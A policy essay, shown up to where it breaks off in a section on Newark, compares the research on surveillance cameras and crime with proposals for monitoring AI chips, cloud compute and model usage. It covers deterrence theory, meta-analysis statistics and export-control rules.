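# What the evidence on camera surveillance implies for monitoring AI compute and usage

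## What would AI monitoring watch, and what is it meant to achieve?

AI monitoring means collecting information about who holds the hardware behind advanced AI systems, who rents it, and what people do with the finished models. Governments, cloud companies and AI developers all do some of this already. Proposals for more have accumulated since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. They differ in what officials or companies would watch, but most rest on the assumption that monitoring will either deter companies, states and users from dangerous or forbidden acts or help someone catch those acts. Criminologists have been testing a similar assumption about surveillance cameras for four decades.

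Most proposals begin with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute is an attractive target because it depends on equipment that is hard to hide or move. Ten thousand chips need their own building, with cooling and a heavy power line, whereas someone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model onto a disk and carry it away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, groups the reasons for focusing on compute under three properties. Compute is detectable because big training runs draw a lot of electricity at a physical site, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count the arithmetic operations.

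Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ of these operations to train it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out total operations from their invoices. For this reason, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want regulators to set their threshold in total operations.

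All three properties hold best for the largest projects. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open model from 2022. That averages 150 kilowatts, which a large supermarket can match. Frontier runs now use far more, but a small run can go unnoticed in the background load, and a power meter alone cannot distinguish model training from climate simulation. Compute figures also come from interested parties, since the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reporting and none has set up an independent technical check.

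### Four kinds of monitoring

Chip tracking lets the manufacturer, or the government that licensed the sale, check whether a buyer's chip is in a particular data centre, but not what work the chip is doing. It is meant to catch diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. Some tracking relies on distributors' shipping records. Newer methods, known as location verification, check where an exported chip physically is. In one version, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known site, and the delay before the answer puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

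Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, saw no technical hurdle to tracking shipments, but put location tracking through secure hardware features in their lowest class of readiness, for ideas without working prototypes. That rating may be out of date. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives have told a US congressman that they could build the kind of tracking Congress is considering. However, building a working location signal is easier than building one that a determined smuggler cannot fake.

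Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and in this case the provider monitors its customers. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which Egan and Heim borrow from banking, a provider verifies who its customers are, keeps records and reports suspicious activity. It also has technical records of the number and type of chips on an account, the hours used, the network layout and the power draw. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that such non-confidential data, most of which providers have anyway, is enough to establish how much compute a job used and what type of job it was, both of which regulators care about. For instance, it can distinguish training a large model from running a finished one for users. The provider does not need to open the customer's files. A government sees only what the provider passes on, and this monitoring does not cover chips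 that a company owns and runs for itself.

Usage monitoring is the only one of the four kinds that lets the watcher read what a person asked for. An AI company reviews the accounts, prompts and outputs of the people who use its models, looking for signs of misuse such as help with malware. Software typically screens these first, and staff review some of what it flags. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on monitoring whole collections of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), so that defenders can spot and shut down coordinated misuse campaigns. However, a company can monitor only its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it unmonitored. Bengio and colleagues put such models 3 to 12 months behind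 the most advanced ones, depending on the capability.

In a data centre inspection, government or international inspectors visit the site, watch the operator, count its chips against an inventory and look for equipment that should not be there. Barnett and colleagues also describe a permanent version, with resident inspectors or tamper-resistant surveillance cameras, and see no technical hurdle to either. Getting the owner to grant access may still be difficult. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware out first. This is a reason to make visits random or give very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Inspectors will miss undeclared sites unless something like infrared imaging detects their waste heat.

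### What cloud providers would do

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, with four roles. As a securer, the provider protects AI systems and their infrastructure, for instance against the theft of a customer's model. As a record keeper, it logs compute use so that policymakers can see what is happening. As a verifier, it checks what customers are doing, for example by comparing a job with the customer's description of it. As an enforcer, it acts against customers who break the rules, most obviously by suspending their accounts.

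Securing protects customers, while the other roles watch or restrain them. Keeping records extends what a provider's billing department already does, but verifying and enforcing make the provider something like a deputy of the state, with its paying customers as the suspects. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US had begun to implement record keeping, and they outlined verification and enforcement as additions.

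### Law, proposal and voluntary practice in December 2026

The legal basis for that record keeping no longer exists. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from hosts of very large chip clusters, and called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari still treats the order as a precedent showing that such reporting is workable. That seems generous, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and, as Ansari also grants, nobody tested its reports against people trying to evade them.

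The newest binding measure is a US interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that narrows a gap in chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

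"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would need a little over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Because the duty depends on knowledge of the end customer, sellers and operators now have a reason to find out who that is.

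In Europe the AI Act's threshold is law, and a developer above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Other American measures are still bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual US defence bill. In November Congress was still deciding whether to include the Chip Security Act. The milder Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

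Usage monitoring is mostly voluntary, and companies do it under their own terms of service. No treaty provides for the inspection of AI data centres, but the Chip Security Act includes on-site audits as one of several options the Commerce Department could choose.

### Deterring, interrupting, recording

Advocates of these schemes often conflate three aims. Deterrence means that a person or organisation refrains from an act because they expect to be caught and punished. Interruption means stopping the act while it is under way. Recording provides evidence that can be used later to prosecute someone, refuse a licence, or better understand what happened.

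The Chip Security Act shows how easily preventing smuggling can be confused with detecting it. Newsroom America describes the bill's location checks as a way to prevent smuggling to China. The committee text that Rehman quotes calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", which would detect smuggling that has already happened. Detection may well prevent later smuggling, but that takes further steps, which can fail.

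Camera schemes differ in a similar way. In active monitoring, someone watches live images or alerts and can send a response. In passive monitoring, the system stores images or logs, and people consult them only if they need to later. Passive monitoring might deter people, but it cannot interrupt what they are doing.

All three aims depend on a chain. The act has to take place where the monitor can observe it; coverage is the share of relevant activity for which this is true. Somebody, or some program, then has to notice it among all the legitimate activity. Ansari reports classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Next, somebody has to attribute the act to a person or organisation. Finally, somebody with the power to respond has to do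 so in time. Write c, n, a and r for the probabilities that these links hold, each one given that the earlier links held. The chance that an act meets with a response is then

p = c × n × a × r

and it falls quickly. Four links that each hold 80% of the time give 41%. Cut coverage to 30%, leave the rest alone, and p drops to 15%. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic explains why superb detection inside one cloud company is worth little if the customer who matters rents elsewhere.

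For interruption, speed matters most. A provider can cut off an account without knowing who is really behind it, so tracing activity to the account is enough. A month-long training run leaves time for someone to read a report and respond, but a chatbot finishes a harmful answer in seconds, so only an automatic block will stop it. Use of smuggled chips is even harder to interrupt. Egan and Heim observe that nobody can recall a chip or control its use after export, while a provider can shut off cloud access at any stage. For recording, identifying the user matters more than speed. A slow investigation may still succeed, but even a perfect log of a shell company's account may not reveal who used it.

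Deterrence needs the whole chain, or at least a belief in it, and the actor has to hold that belief before the act. What counts is the actor's own estimate of p, which criminologists call the perceived certainty of punishment. In the simplest model, a person refrains when

perceived p × S > G

where S is the cost of the penalty to that person and G the gain from the act. A convincing dummy camera raises perceived p although the real p has not moved. A hidden camera can help to convict a thief whom it did nothing to discourage. And if S is close to zero, as it may be for a buyer whose own government approves of the purchase and will not extradite anyone, even certain detection leaves the inequality unsatisfied.

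### Displacement, diffusion and the camera studies

Monitoring can cause displacement, which occurs when guarding against an offence shifts it to another place, time, target or method. If a supermarket locks up its razor blades, for example, thieves may take batteries or go to the chemist next door. Similarly, Ansari notes that if one cloud provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several providers or jurisdictions.

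Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement. Offending also falls in places, or against targets, that nobody guarded. If ticket inspectors ride a few trams without announcing which, passengers may start paying on all of them. Chip smugglers might become similarly cautious if they cannot tell which chips report their location. Counting offences only at the guarded spot misses both effects, so it overstates a scheme's benefit if offending has moved nearby and understates it if offending nearby has also fallen.

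AI monitoring is too new to have a record of careful before-and-after comparisons, and the people it targets have strong reasons to withhold their data. Surveillance cameras do have such a record. Researchers have compared the change in crime after cameras were installed with the change over the same period in similar areas without them. Some also measured crime in the surrounding streets to detect displacement or diffusion, and in a few trials researchers chose the camera sites at random. Chip brokers and state laboratories are very different from car thieves, so no finding carries over automatically. But few other bodies of controlled research on how being watched affects behaviour are this large. The studies also cover a useful range of settings, including car parks and town centres, and cameras with an attentive operator and cameras that nobody was watching.

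## How much do surveillance cameras reduce crime?

Cameras reduce recorded crime by about an eighth on average, according to *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the main synthesis of four decades of research on closed-circuit television (CCTV). The review pooled 76 evaluations, 34 of them British and 24 American. It included only evaluations where cameras were the main measure against crime and where researchers counted crimes before and after installation, in both a watched area and a control area. Follow-up lasted from two months to five years, averaging about 17 months.

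The average combines very different results. Crime fell a lot in car parks and hardly at all in the typical town centre, and the studies that measured violence, taken together, found no significant fall. Better-designed studies of busy city locations have since found falls of around 20%, while a randomised trial in car parks found no effect. A fall of an eighth is a fair starting estimate for cameras in general, but any one scheme's effect could be quite different.

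### From a ratio to a percentage

Piza and colleagues measured each result as a relative effect size, which compares the change in crime in the watched area with the change in the control area. Suppose that recorded crimes fall from 200 to 160 a year where cameras go up, and from 200 to 182 in a similar area without them. Then

relative effect size = (200 × 182) / (160 × 200) = 1.14

Crime fell by 9% in the control area, so the watched area would probably have recorded 182 crimes without cameras. It recorded 160, which is 12% fewer. An official who looked only at the watched area would have credited the cameras with the whole 20% fall.

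Results from real schemes can mislead in the same way. *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008) describes three car parks in the London borough of Sutton where vehicle crime fell by 57% in the year after cameras were installed. Vehicle crime also fell by 36% and 40% in the two control areas, so the fall relative to those areas was about 30%.

The pooled ratio across all 76 evaluations is also 1.14, which is equivalent to a 12.3% fall in crime (1 − 1/1.14). *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, the College of Policing's summary of the research for British police, gives 13%, presumably because it used a less rounded ratio.

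A third figure is also in circulation. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, written for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, convert the same 1.14 into a fall of 10.1%. They treat the ratio as an odds ratio, a measure that suits outcomes which each person either has or does not have, such as recovering from an illness. An odds ratio gives a percentage only if you also assume how common the outcome is in the control group. With R for the ratio and p for that share, the relative fall is

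(R − 1) / (R + p/(1 − p))

In their annex, they assume that p is 25%, which gives 9.5%. A p of about 20% would give 10.1%. The smaller p is, the closer the answer comes to 12.3%.

A count of crimes has no such share, because it records incidents, not how many people in a group offended. Welsh and Farrington, who used the same measure in their earlier review, interpret it as a ratio of incident rates, which requires no assumption about p. The ratio is therefore better translated as a fall of 12% or 13%. The choice of translation matters less than the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio is 1.07 to 1.22, which corresponds to a fall of between 7% and 18%.

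### Why one study rarely settles it

Crime counts fluctuate from year to year, and this makes single evaluations weak. If crimes occurred purely at random, the variance of the logarithm of the relative effect size would be

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where a, b, c and d are the four crime counts. Real counts vary more than that, so Welsh and Farrington multiply each term by 1.2 plus 0.0008 times the count. In the invented example above, the adjusted 95% interval stretches from a 37% fall to a 23% rise. Nobody could tell from that one study whether the cameras had worked.

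Studying larger areas makes effects easier to detect, but only up to a point. The average area in the CCTV studies had about 760 crimes, and with four counts of that size, a scheme would need a relative fall of about 17% to reach statistical significance. A typical evaluation will therefore usually miss a true effect of 12%, so "no significant effect" in a single study is poor evidence that cameras did nothing. Pooling studies gets around this problem. Evaluations of chip tracking would have the same problem, with far fewer known cases.

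### Car parks, town centres and types of crime

The pooled results differ by setting and type of crime. The percentages below are from the College of Policing and are all relative to control areas.

| Setting or type of crime | Evaluations | Change in recorded crime |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% fall |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% fall |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
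| Public housing | 10 | No significant effect |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant effect |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% fall |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant effect |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant effect |

Cameras appear to reduce crime most in car parks, where the estimated fall is 37%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5% to 58%. It draws on eight studies and is lower than the 51% that Welsh and Farrington estimated earlier from six. In all six of those schemes, the operators also added other measures, such as better lighting, fencing or security staff, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the cameras alone.

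There are still good reasons to expect cameras to work well in car parks. A car park is a small, bounded site, and cameras covered nearly all of it in the two schemes that reported coverage. A town centre is large and open, with many kinds of offence. Of the 33 town-centre evaluations, seven reported a fall in crime, three reported a rise and the rest found no clear change. In scale and openness, a declared data centre is more like a car park, and the worldwide market for rented computing power is more like a town centre.

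The estimate for violence is fairly precise for a null result. The ratio is 1.05, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.16, which is compatible with effects from a 5% rise to a 14% fall. The drug result is weaker than it looks in the table, because it comes from six studies and its interval starts at 1.01.

Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance Cameras and Crime*, favours a common explanation for why cameras would reduce theft but not violence, which is that thieves plan and weigh the risk of getting caught, while people who start fights mostly do not. If this is right, it is mildly encouraging for AI monitoring, because diverting a shipment of chips takes planning. But police records may also hide a fall in violence, if cameras bring more fights to police attention.

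### How far to trust the average

The 76 results vary far more than chance would produce. Gaffney and colleagues report an I² of 86.4%, which means that about 86% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in effect rather than random noise. This is unsurprising, since the studies cover settings as different as multi-storey car parks in England and streets in South Korea.

The confidence interval of 7% to 18% is for the average effect across all these places, so it is much too narrow as a forecast for a new site. If the studies carry about equal weight and the true effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published figures suggest that 95% of new sites would see a change in crime roughly between a 50% decrease and a 50% increase. The upper end of that range is probably too pessimistic, because only three of the 76 evaluations reported a statistically significant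 increase. Even so, a council that installs cameras because of the average effect could plausibly see no benefit.

Appraisers have also disagreed about the quality of the review. Gaffney and colleagues rate it "low" on a modified version of AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for systematic reviews. They object that it does not report whether two people independently selected the studies and extracted the data, has no table describing the included studies, and does not assess each study for bias. The College of Policing rates the same evidence "strong" and "very strong", its upper grades. It judges the review systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, and approves of its search strategy and its test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

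The "low" rating seems a little harsh. The checklist's scoring guide allows a "yes" on bias if a review discusses any source of bias, including publication bias, and a "yes" on heterogeneity if it reports a statistic for it. Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that Piza and colleagues did both, yet mark both items "no". The complaint about individual studies is more serious. Flaws in those studies carry over into the pooled average, and Welsh and Farrington admit that the investigators in some of the older evaluations gave too little detail to show that the control area was comparable on the most important factors, such as crime rate or poverty.

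### When watching raises the count

Nearly all these studies count the crimes that police record, and cameras can change the share of crimes that police record. An operator may spot a fight that nobody would have reported. Suppose that cameras cut the true number of offences from 1,000 to 800, while the share that police record rises from 40% to 50%. Police would record 400 offences both before and after, so the 20% fall would not appear in their figures.

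After Cambridge put 30 cameras in its city centre, recorded crime fell by 14% in the watched area and by 27% in a shopping area without street cameras, according to Welsh and Farrington, who both worked on the evaluation. By the usual calculation, that is a rise of 18% relative to the shopping area. The researchers also asked people in both areas whether they had been insulted, threatened, assaulted or mugged in the past year. The share who said yes rose by three percentage points in each, from 26% to 29% in the watched area and from 11% to 14% in the shopping area. The cameras seem to have made no difference to how many people became victims, but they may have led people to report more crimes, or police to record more.

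A study of several British town centres found that after cameras went up, police recorded more violence but emergency departments treated fewer assault victims. The researchers argued that officers were hearing about more fights, arriving sooner and stopping them before anyone was badly hurt.

That may well be right, but the argument is risky without the hospital data, because defenders of any failed scheme could say that the cameras had merely revealed more crime. Independent measures do not always show a benefit, either. A large British evaluation by Gill and Spriggs in 2005 covered 13 camera projects, and Alexandrie notes that its victim surveys found no statistically significant change in crime. If the cameras had caused a large reduction in crime that the police figures missed, the surveys should have detected some of it.

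AI monitoring will have the same problem more severely, because the monitor will often be the only source of data. An AI company that starts screening accounts will find more misuse in its first year than it did before, whether or not misuse has increased. Critics could cite those figures as evidence that the programme failed, while the company cites them as evidence that it worked. Settling the dispute would require a measure independent of the screening, as the hospital records were independent of the cameras. For chip tracking, one candidate is the black-market price of restricted chips, which should rise if smuggling has become harder.

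### Randomised trials and accidental timing

Officials don't choose camera sites at random, which makes the cameras' effect hard to measure. They often install cameras where crime has just risen. If the rise was a fluke, crime will fall again by itself and the cameras will seem to have worked. If it has a lasting cause, such as a new nightclub, crime may keep rising and the cameras will seem useless or even harmful. A control area solves this only if crime there was already following the same trend.

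Alexandrie, then research director at a Swedish security organisation, reviewed seven studies whose designs deal with this better. In two, researchers assigned cameras at random. The other five were natural experiments, in which something unrelated to crime, usually paperwork, determined which places got cameras first. Places still waiting for cameras served as the comparison.

In one of the randomised trials, researchers put a mixture of working and dummy cameras in a randomly chosen subset of 100 commuter parking facilities in the Washington DC area. They found no significant change in car theft, theft from cars or any other offence they counted. Alexandrie suggests that this result may differ from the earlier 37% figure because the Washington cameras had no live operators directing patrols, whereas most earlier car-park schemes had operators. The earlier studies may also have overstated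 the effect. The trial is a good reason to treat 37% as an upper estimate for what cameras do by themselves.

The other trial, in 25 American shops, found 73% less theft of razor blades where cameras hung in the aisle. Alexandrie advises caution because employees miscounted stock, some shops may have dropped out, and 25 shops are few to split across several experimental conditions.

In a natural experiment in San Francisco, property crime fell by about 30% around 19 camera sites, with no significant change in overall violence. In another, at 13 Swedish football grounds, referees reported 64% fewer incidents of spectators throwing things onto the pitch. Spectators rarely plan to do this, so the result does not fit well with the idea that cameras deter only planned crimes. How easily offenders can be identified may matter more than planning, since a spectator in a numbered seat is easy to identify.

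The other three natural experiments covered an underground railway and the streets of two Latin American cities.

Stockholm's subway stations received cameras at different times from 2006 onwards because some permits took longer to process than others. *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) found that crime fell by about 25% at stations in the city centre, although some of it moved to the surrounding area. The fall was in pickpocketing and robbery, which Priks describes as planned crimes. Assaults did not change significantly, and neither did crime at suburban stations or across the whole network. Priks suggests that the cameras worked in the centre because guards and police officers were close enough to respond quickly. The cameras cost about $2,000 for each crime prevented.

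In early 2013, Medellín, Colombia, chose 587 high-crime sites for new cameras without ranking them. Permits, power connections and contractors' schedules then determined the order of installation, and by April 2015 the city had installed 448. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) divided the areas around these sites into 22,571 squares, each 70 metres across. It compared squares within 120 metres of a working camera, roughly as far as an operator could see clearly, with squares more than 300 metres from one.

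Before installation, crime had followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, the watched squares had 0.0114 fewer reported crimes a month, a fall of 19% against an average of 0.0608. The fall was 26% within 60 metres of a camera and 14% between 60 and 120 metres, as we would expect if the cameras were responsible. Gómez and colleagues also reassigned the cameras to random places in their data 100 times, and these placements almost never produced an effect as large as the real one.

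Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime (homicide and assault) by 26%. The drop in violent crime contradicts both the pooled average and the Stockholm study. It is based on few incidents, about one a month for every hundred squares, but it is statistically significant and is a reason to be less confident that violent offenders ignore cameras.

Medellín hired no extra operators for the new cameras, so each of the 12 on a shift went from watching 32 cameras to 69. Arrests in the watched squares did not change significantly, so Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras worked mainly by deterring people. The cameras cost about $10,000 each, or roughly $6,700 for each crime prevented during the study. The cost per crime prevented would fall as the cameras stayed in use.

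Munyo and Rossi (2020), in *Police‐Monitored Cameras and Crime*, found that crime fell by about 20% in monitored areas of Montevideo, Uruguay, relative to a control group outside the city. Police officers watched the cameras continuously and sent patrols when they saw a crime. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Safe City* therefore attributes the fall to the combination of cameras and a greater police presence.

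Alexandrie's review takes its figures for Medellín (24%) and Montevideo (28%) from early drafts. The later versions report 19% and 20%. The Montevideo draft also reported that crime had simply moved to other parts of the city, but the published article found no evidence of this. With these revisions, the three city studies agree fairly well that crime fell by about a fifth to a quarter in busy places.

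It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In Medellín, the effect grew over the study period. In Hartlepool, in north-east England, car thefts fell by 59% over two years in car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, but the evaluator noticed that the advantage was shrinking by the end. The pooled studies had an average follow-up of 17 months, so they provide little evidence about the fifth year of a scheme.

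### What newer evidence adds

*What Is the Effect of Police Interventions and Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, SNS, 2024) reviews studies that address site selection and estimates that cameras reduce urban crime, especially theft, by 20% to 25%. It also cites evidence that cameras reduced violence in disadvantaged areas of Gothenburg, Sweden. The review supports an estimate above 13% for theft in busy public places, and the Gothenburg and Medellín results weaken the case that cameras never affect violence. The higher theft estimate does not conflict with the pooled average, which includes many quieter places and weaker schemes.

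None of these estimates should be applied to cameras with automated recognition, where software picks out a face, a number plate or a suspicious movement. The evaluations that Piza and colleagues pooled go up to 2017, and the Victorian Government notes in its summary of their review that newer technologies to help with monitoring had not yet been tested. Such software could make a large difference in a city like Medellín, where one person had 69 cameras to watch. It would make someone more likely to notice an offence, but the police would still have to respond.

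## When do cameras deter, and when do they only record?

A camera deters people if they expect unpleasant consequences from being seen. The camera only produces a picture, so the consequences have to come from a guard, a police officer or an automatic fine. Camera schemes differ enormously in how reliably this happens, which is probably part of why crime fell sharply under some schemes and hardly changed under others. The evidence is messier, though, than the usual summary that cameras work only if someone watches them.

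### Certainty and severity

Deterrence theory began with the Enlightenment philosophers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who thought that how well a threatened punishment deters depends on its certainty, severity and speed. In *Deterrence*, a review of the modern research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. There is much less evidence about whether the certainty of being charged, convicted or sentenced deters them.

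Making a long sentence longer seems to achieve little. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, harsher federal sentences for gun crimes by people with a felony record had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to the tougher adult ones.

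Short penalties that were nearly certain worked better. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a brief spell in jail strongly motivated people who had not paid court fines to pay them. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. A certain consequence deters people only if it is also unpleasant.

The risk of being caught may deter people more than the sentence does, because much of the harm to them comes with the arrest. Family and friends find out, and the person may lose a job, whatever the court decides later. Criminologists call the fear of these consequences "fear of arrest". It is a reason to expect monitoring to deter people and companies with a reputation to protect more than it deters a shell company that exists only to buy chips and has no reputation to lose.

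### Guarding and catching

*Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) distinguishes two roles for police. Officers act as "sentinels" when they guard a target, and their presence makes a thief give up before starting. They act as "apprehension agents" when they arrive after a crime and try to find and catch whoever did it. An arrest may discourage someone in future, but it comes only after deterrence has failed in that case.

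When German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force during the Second World War, they created a crude test of whether police presence deters crime. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, rose less. Concentrating patrols in the places with the most crime also reduces crime fairly reliably, with significant falls in 20 of 25 tests. However, researchers have found no evidence that answering emergency calls faster leads to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left.

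A camera can help guard a place by letting guards see further, provided an operator is watching and can send someone. If nobody is watching, the camera records evidence that detectives can use later.

Nagin and colleagues formalise the sentinel's job with a model in which every criminal opportunity carries some risk of capture. An offender takes an opportunity if the risk is no higher than

p* = (G − C − K) / (s × S)

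where G is the gain, C covers costs unrelated to punishment (such as a victim who fights back), K is the smallest profit that makes the crime worthwhile, s is the chance that a captured offender gets punished, and S is how much the punishment hurts. This extends the simpler inequality for deterrence given earlier, and it has a surprising consequence for how to measure success.

Suppose that safe opportunities for crime are scarce, so that the share of opportunities with a risk of being caught below any level x is x³. If offenders accept risks up to 40%, they take 6.4% of all opportunities, and police catch them in 30% of those crimes. If better guarding then raises the risk above 40% for every opportunity where it was between 30% and 40%, offenders take only 2.7% of opportunities. Crime has fallen by more than half, but police now solve only 22.5% of crimes, because the remaining crimes were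 always the hardest to solve.

Monitoring can also increase arrests without preventing any crime. If it raises the risk of arrest from 10% to 30% at some targets that were very safe for offenders, offenders will still attack all of those targets, and police will make three times as many arrests there. For this reason, Nagin and colleagues call the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve, a fundamentally flawed measure of prevention. An export control agency's count of smuggling prosecutions has the same flaw.

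The model also depends on offenders noticing when the real risk changes. *Toward a Theory of Police Effects* describes a dispute over this between Nagin and colleagues and the criminologists Pickett and Roche. The dispute matters for cameras because a thief can see a camera but can't see whether anyone is watching through it.

### What offenders make of cameras

Two researchers interviewed 77 men in five British prisons, including burglars, street robbers and card fraudsters. Most did not see cameras as a serious threat. They were more concerned about the police, and about whether officers could respond to what a camera showed. Men who had been caught or convicted with the help of footage were significantly more likely to say that cameras raised the risk.

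We can learn little from these interviews about people who saw a camera and decided not to offend, because prisoners are people whom deterrence failed to stop. Interviews with 899 people in police custody in four Australian cities have a similar bias, but the answers were more mixed. Detainees tended to think cameras reduced crime, and some said cameras had stopped them from offending. A substantial proportion said cameras made no difference to them, and many knew simple ways around a camera, such as covering their face or looking away.

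Offenders seem to learn from experience. Nagin and colleagues cite two studies in which people raised their estimate of the risk of being caught after an arrest. It also seems plausible that people lower their estimate when they offend and are not arrested. A San Francisco police inspector told researchers that people went on offending in front of the city's cameras once they realised that no arrests followed. If offenders do learn this way, unattended cameras should lose their deterrent effect over time.

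Medellín doesn't fit this argument neatly, because arrests near the new cameras did not rise, yet crime fell and the effect grew over about two years. Perhaps offenders learn slowly when they rarely see what happens to other offenders. A small risk of being filmed may also be enough to deter many of them, in which case certainty matters less than Nagin's review suggests.

### Watched and unwatched cameras

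Piza and colleagues compared active with passive monitoring, and cameras on their own with cameras combined with other measures, such as fences or guards. The table shows their results as Gaffney and colleagues report them, with each ratio converted directly into a percentage.

| Scheme | Evaluations | Relative effect size (95% interval) | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring | 54 | 1.17 (1.08 to 1.27) | 15% fall |
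| Passive monitoring | 22 at most | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.08) | 2% fall, not significant |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | 34% fall |
| Cameras with one other measure | 26 | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.18) | 7% fall, not significant |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 8% fall, not significant |

Active schemes cut crime by 15% and passive ones by almost nothing. The difference is far larger than chance would normally produce, which suggests that cameras deter crime mainly in active schemes.

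The comparison between active and passive cameras is partly a comparison between Britain and other countries. Of the 34 British evaluations, 30 covered active schemes and the other four did not specify the type. British schemes also did better in general, with an average ratio of 1.26, or a fall in crime of about 21%.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If every evaluation carries equal weight, and the 30 active British schemes match the British average, then the 24 active schemes in other countries must average about 1.07. That is a 6% fall, compared with 2% for passive schemes. The gap between the two shrinks from about 13 percentage points to four, which could easily be due to chance. The evaluations were not actually weighted equally, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the headline comparison clearly overstates how sure we can be.

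The result for packages has the same problem, since 12 of the 14 evaluations were British. Six of the eight evaluations in car parks, where cameras have done best, were also British. Fences and guards also prevent some crime on their own, so the 34% can't be attributed to cameras alone. The College of Policing lists seven ways in which cameras might reduce crime, from a higher risk of capture to greater community pride, and notes that none of the reviews tested any of them.

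"Active" is also a loose label. Gaffney and colleagues summarise an evaluation of 13 English camera projects in which control rooms often had no direct line to the police. In those control rooms, operators who saw a crime could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority. Several schemes had cameras that performed poorly at night, and some planners chose camera positions in winter that leaves blocked in summer. If many of the active schemes in the average were like this, 15% understates what a well-run control room can do.

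The studies with stronger designs support the same conclusion as the headline comparison, but less strongly. Crime fell in Montevideo, where police watched the screens and sent patrols, but not in the Washington car parks, where nobody did. But these places also differ in many other ways. Researchers ran a cleaner test in Newark, where they kept the cameras and the city the same and changed only the response.

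### Newark's control room

Police in Newark, New Jersey, a city of about 277,000 people with a long history of serious violence, began installing street cameras in 2007. In the first 19 weeks, camera operators reported an average of 26.84 incidents a week, and officers took an average of 9.47 enforcement actions a week, such as arrests. After the system had grown to 146 cameras, the averages were 2.11 incidents and 1.22 enforcement actions a week.

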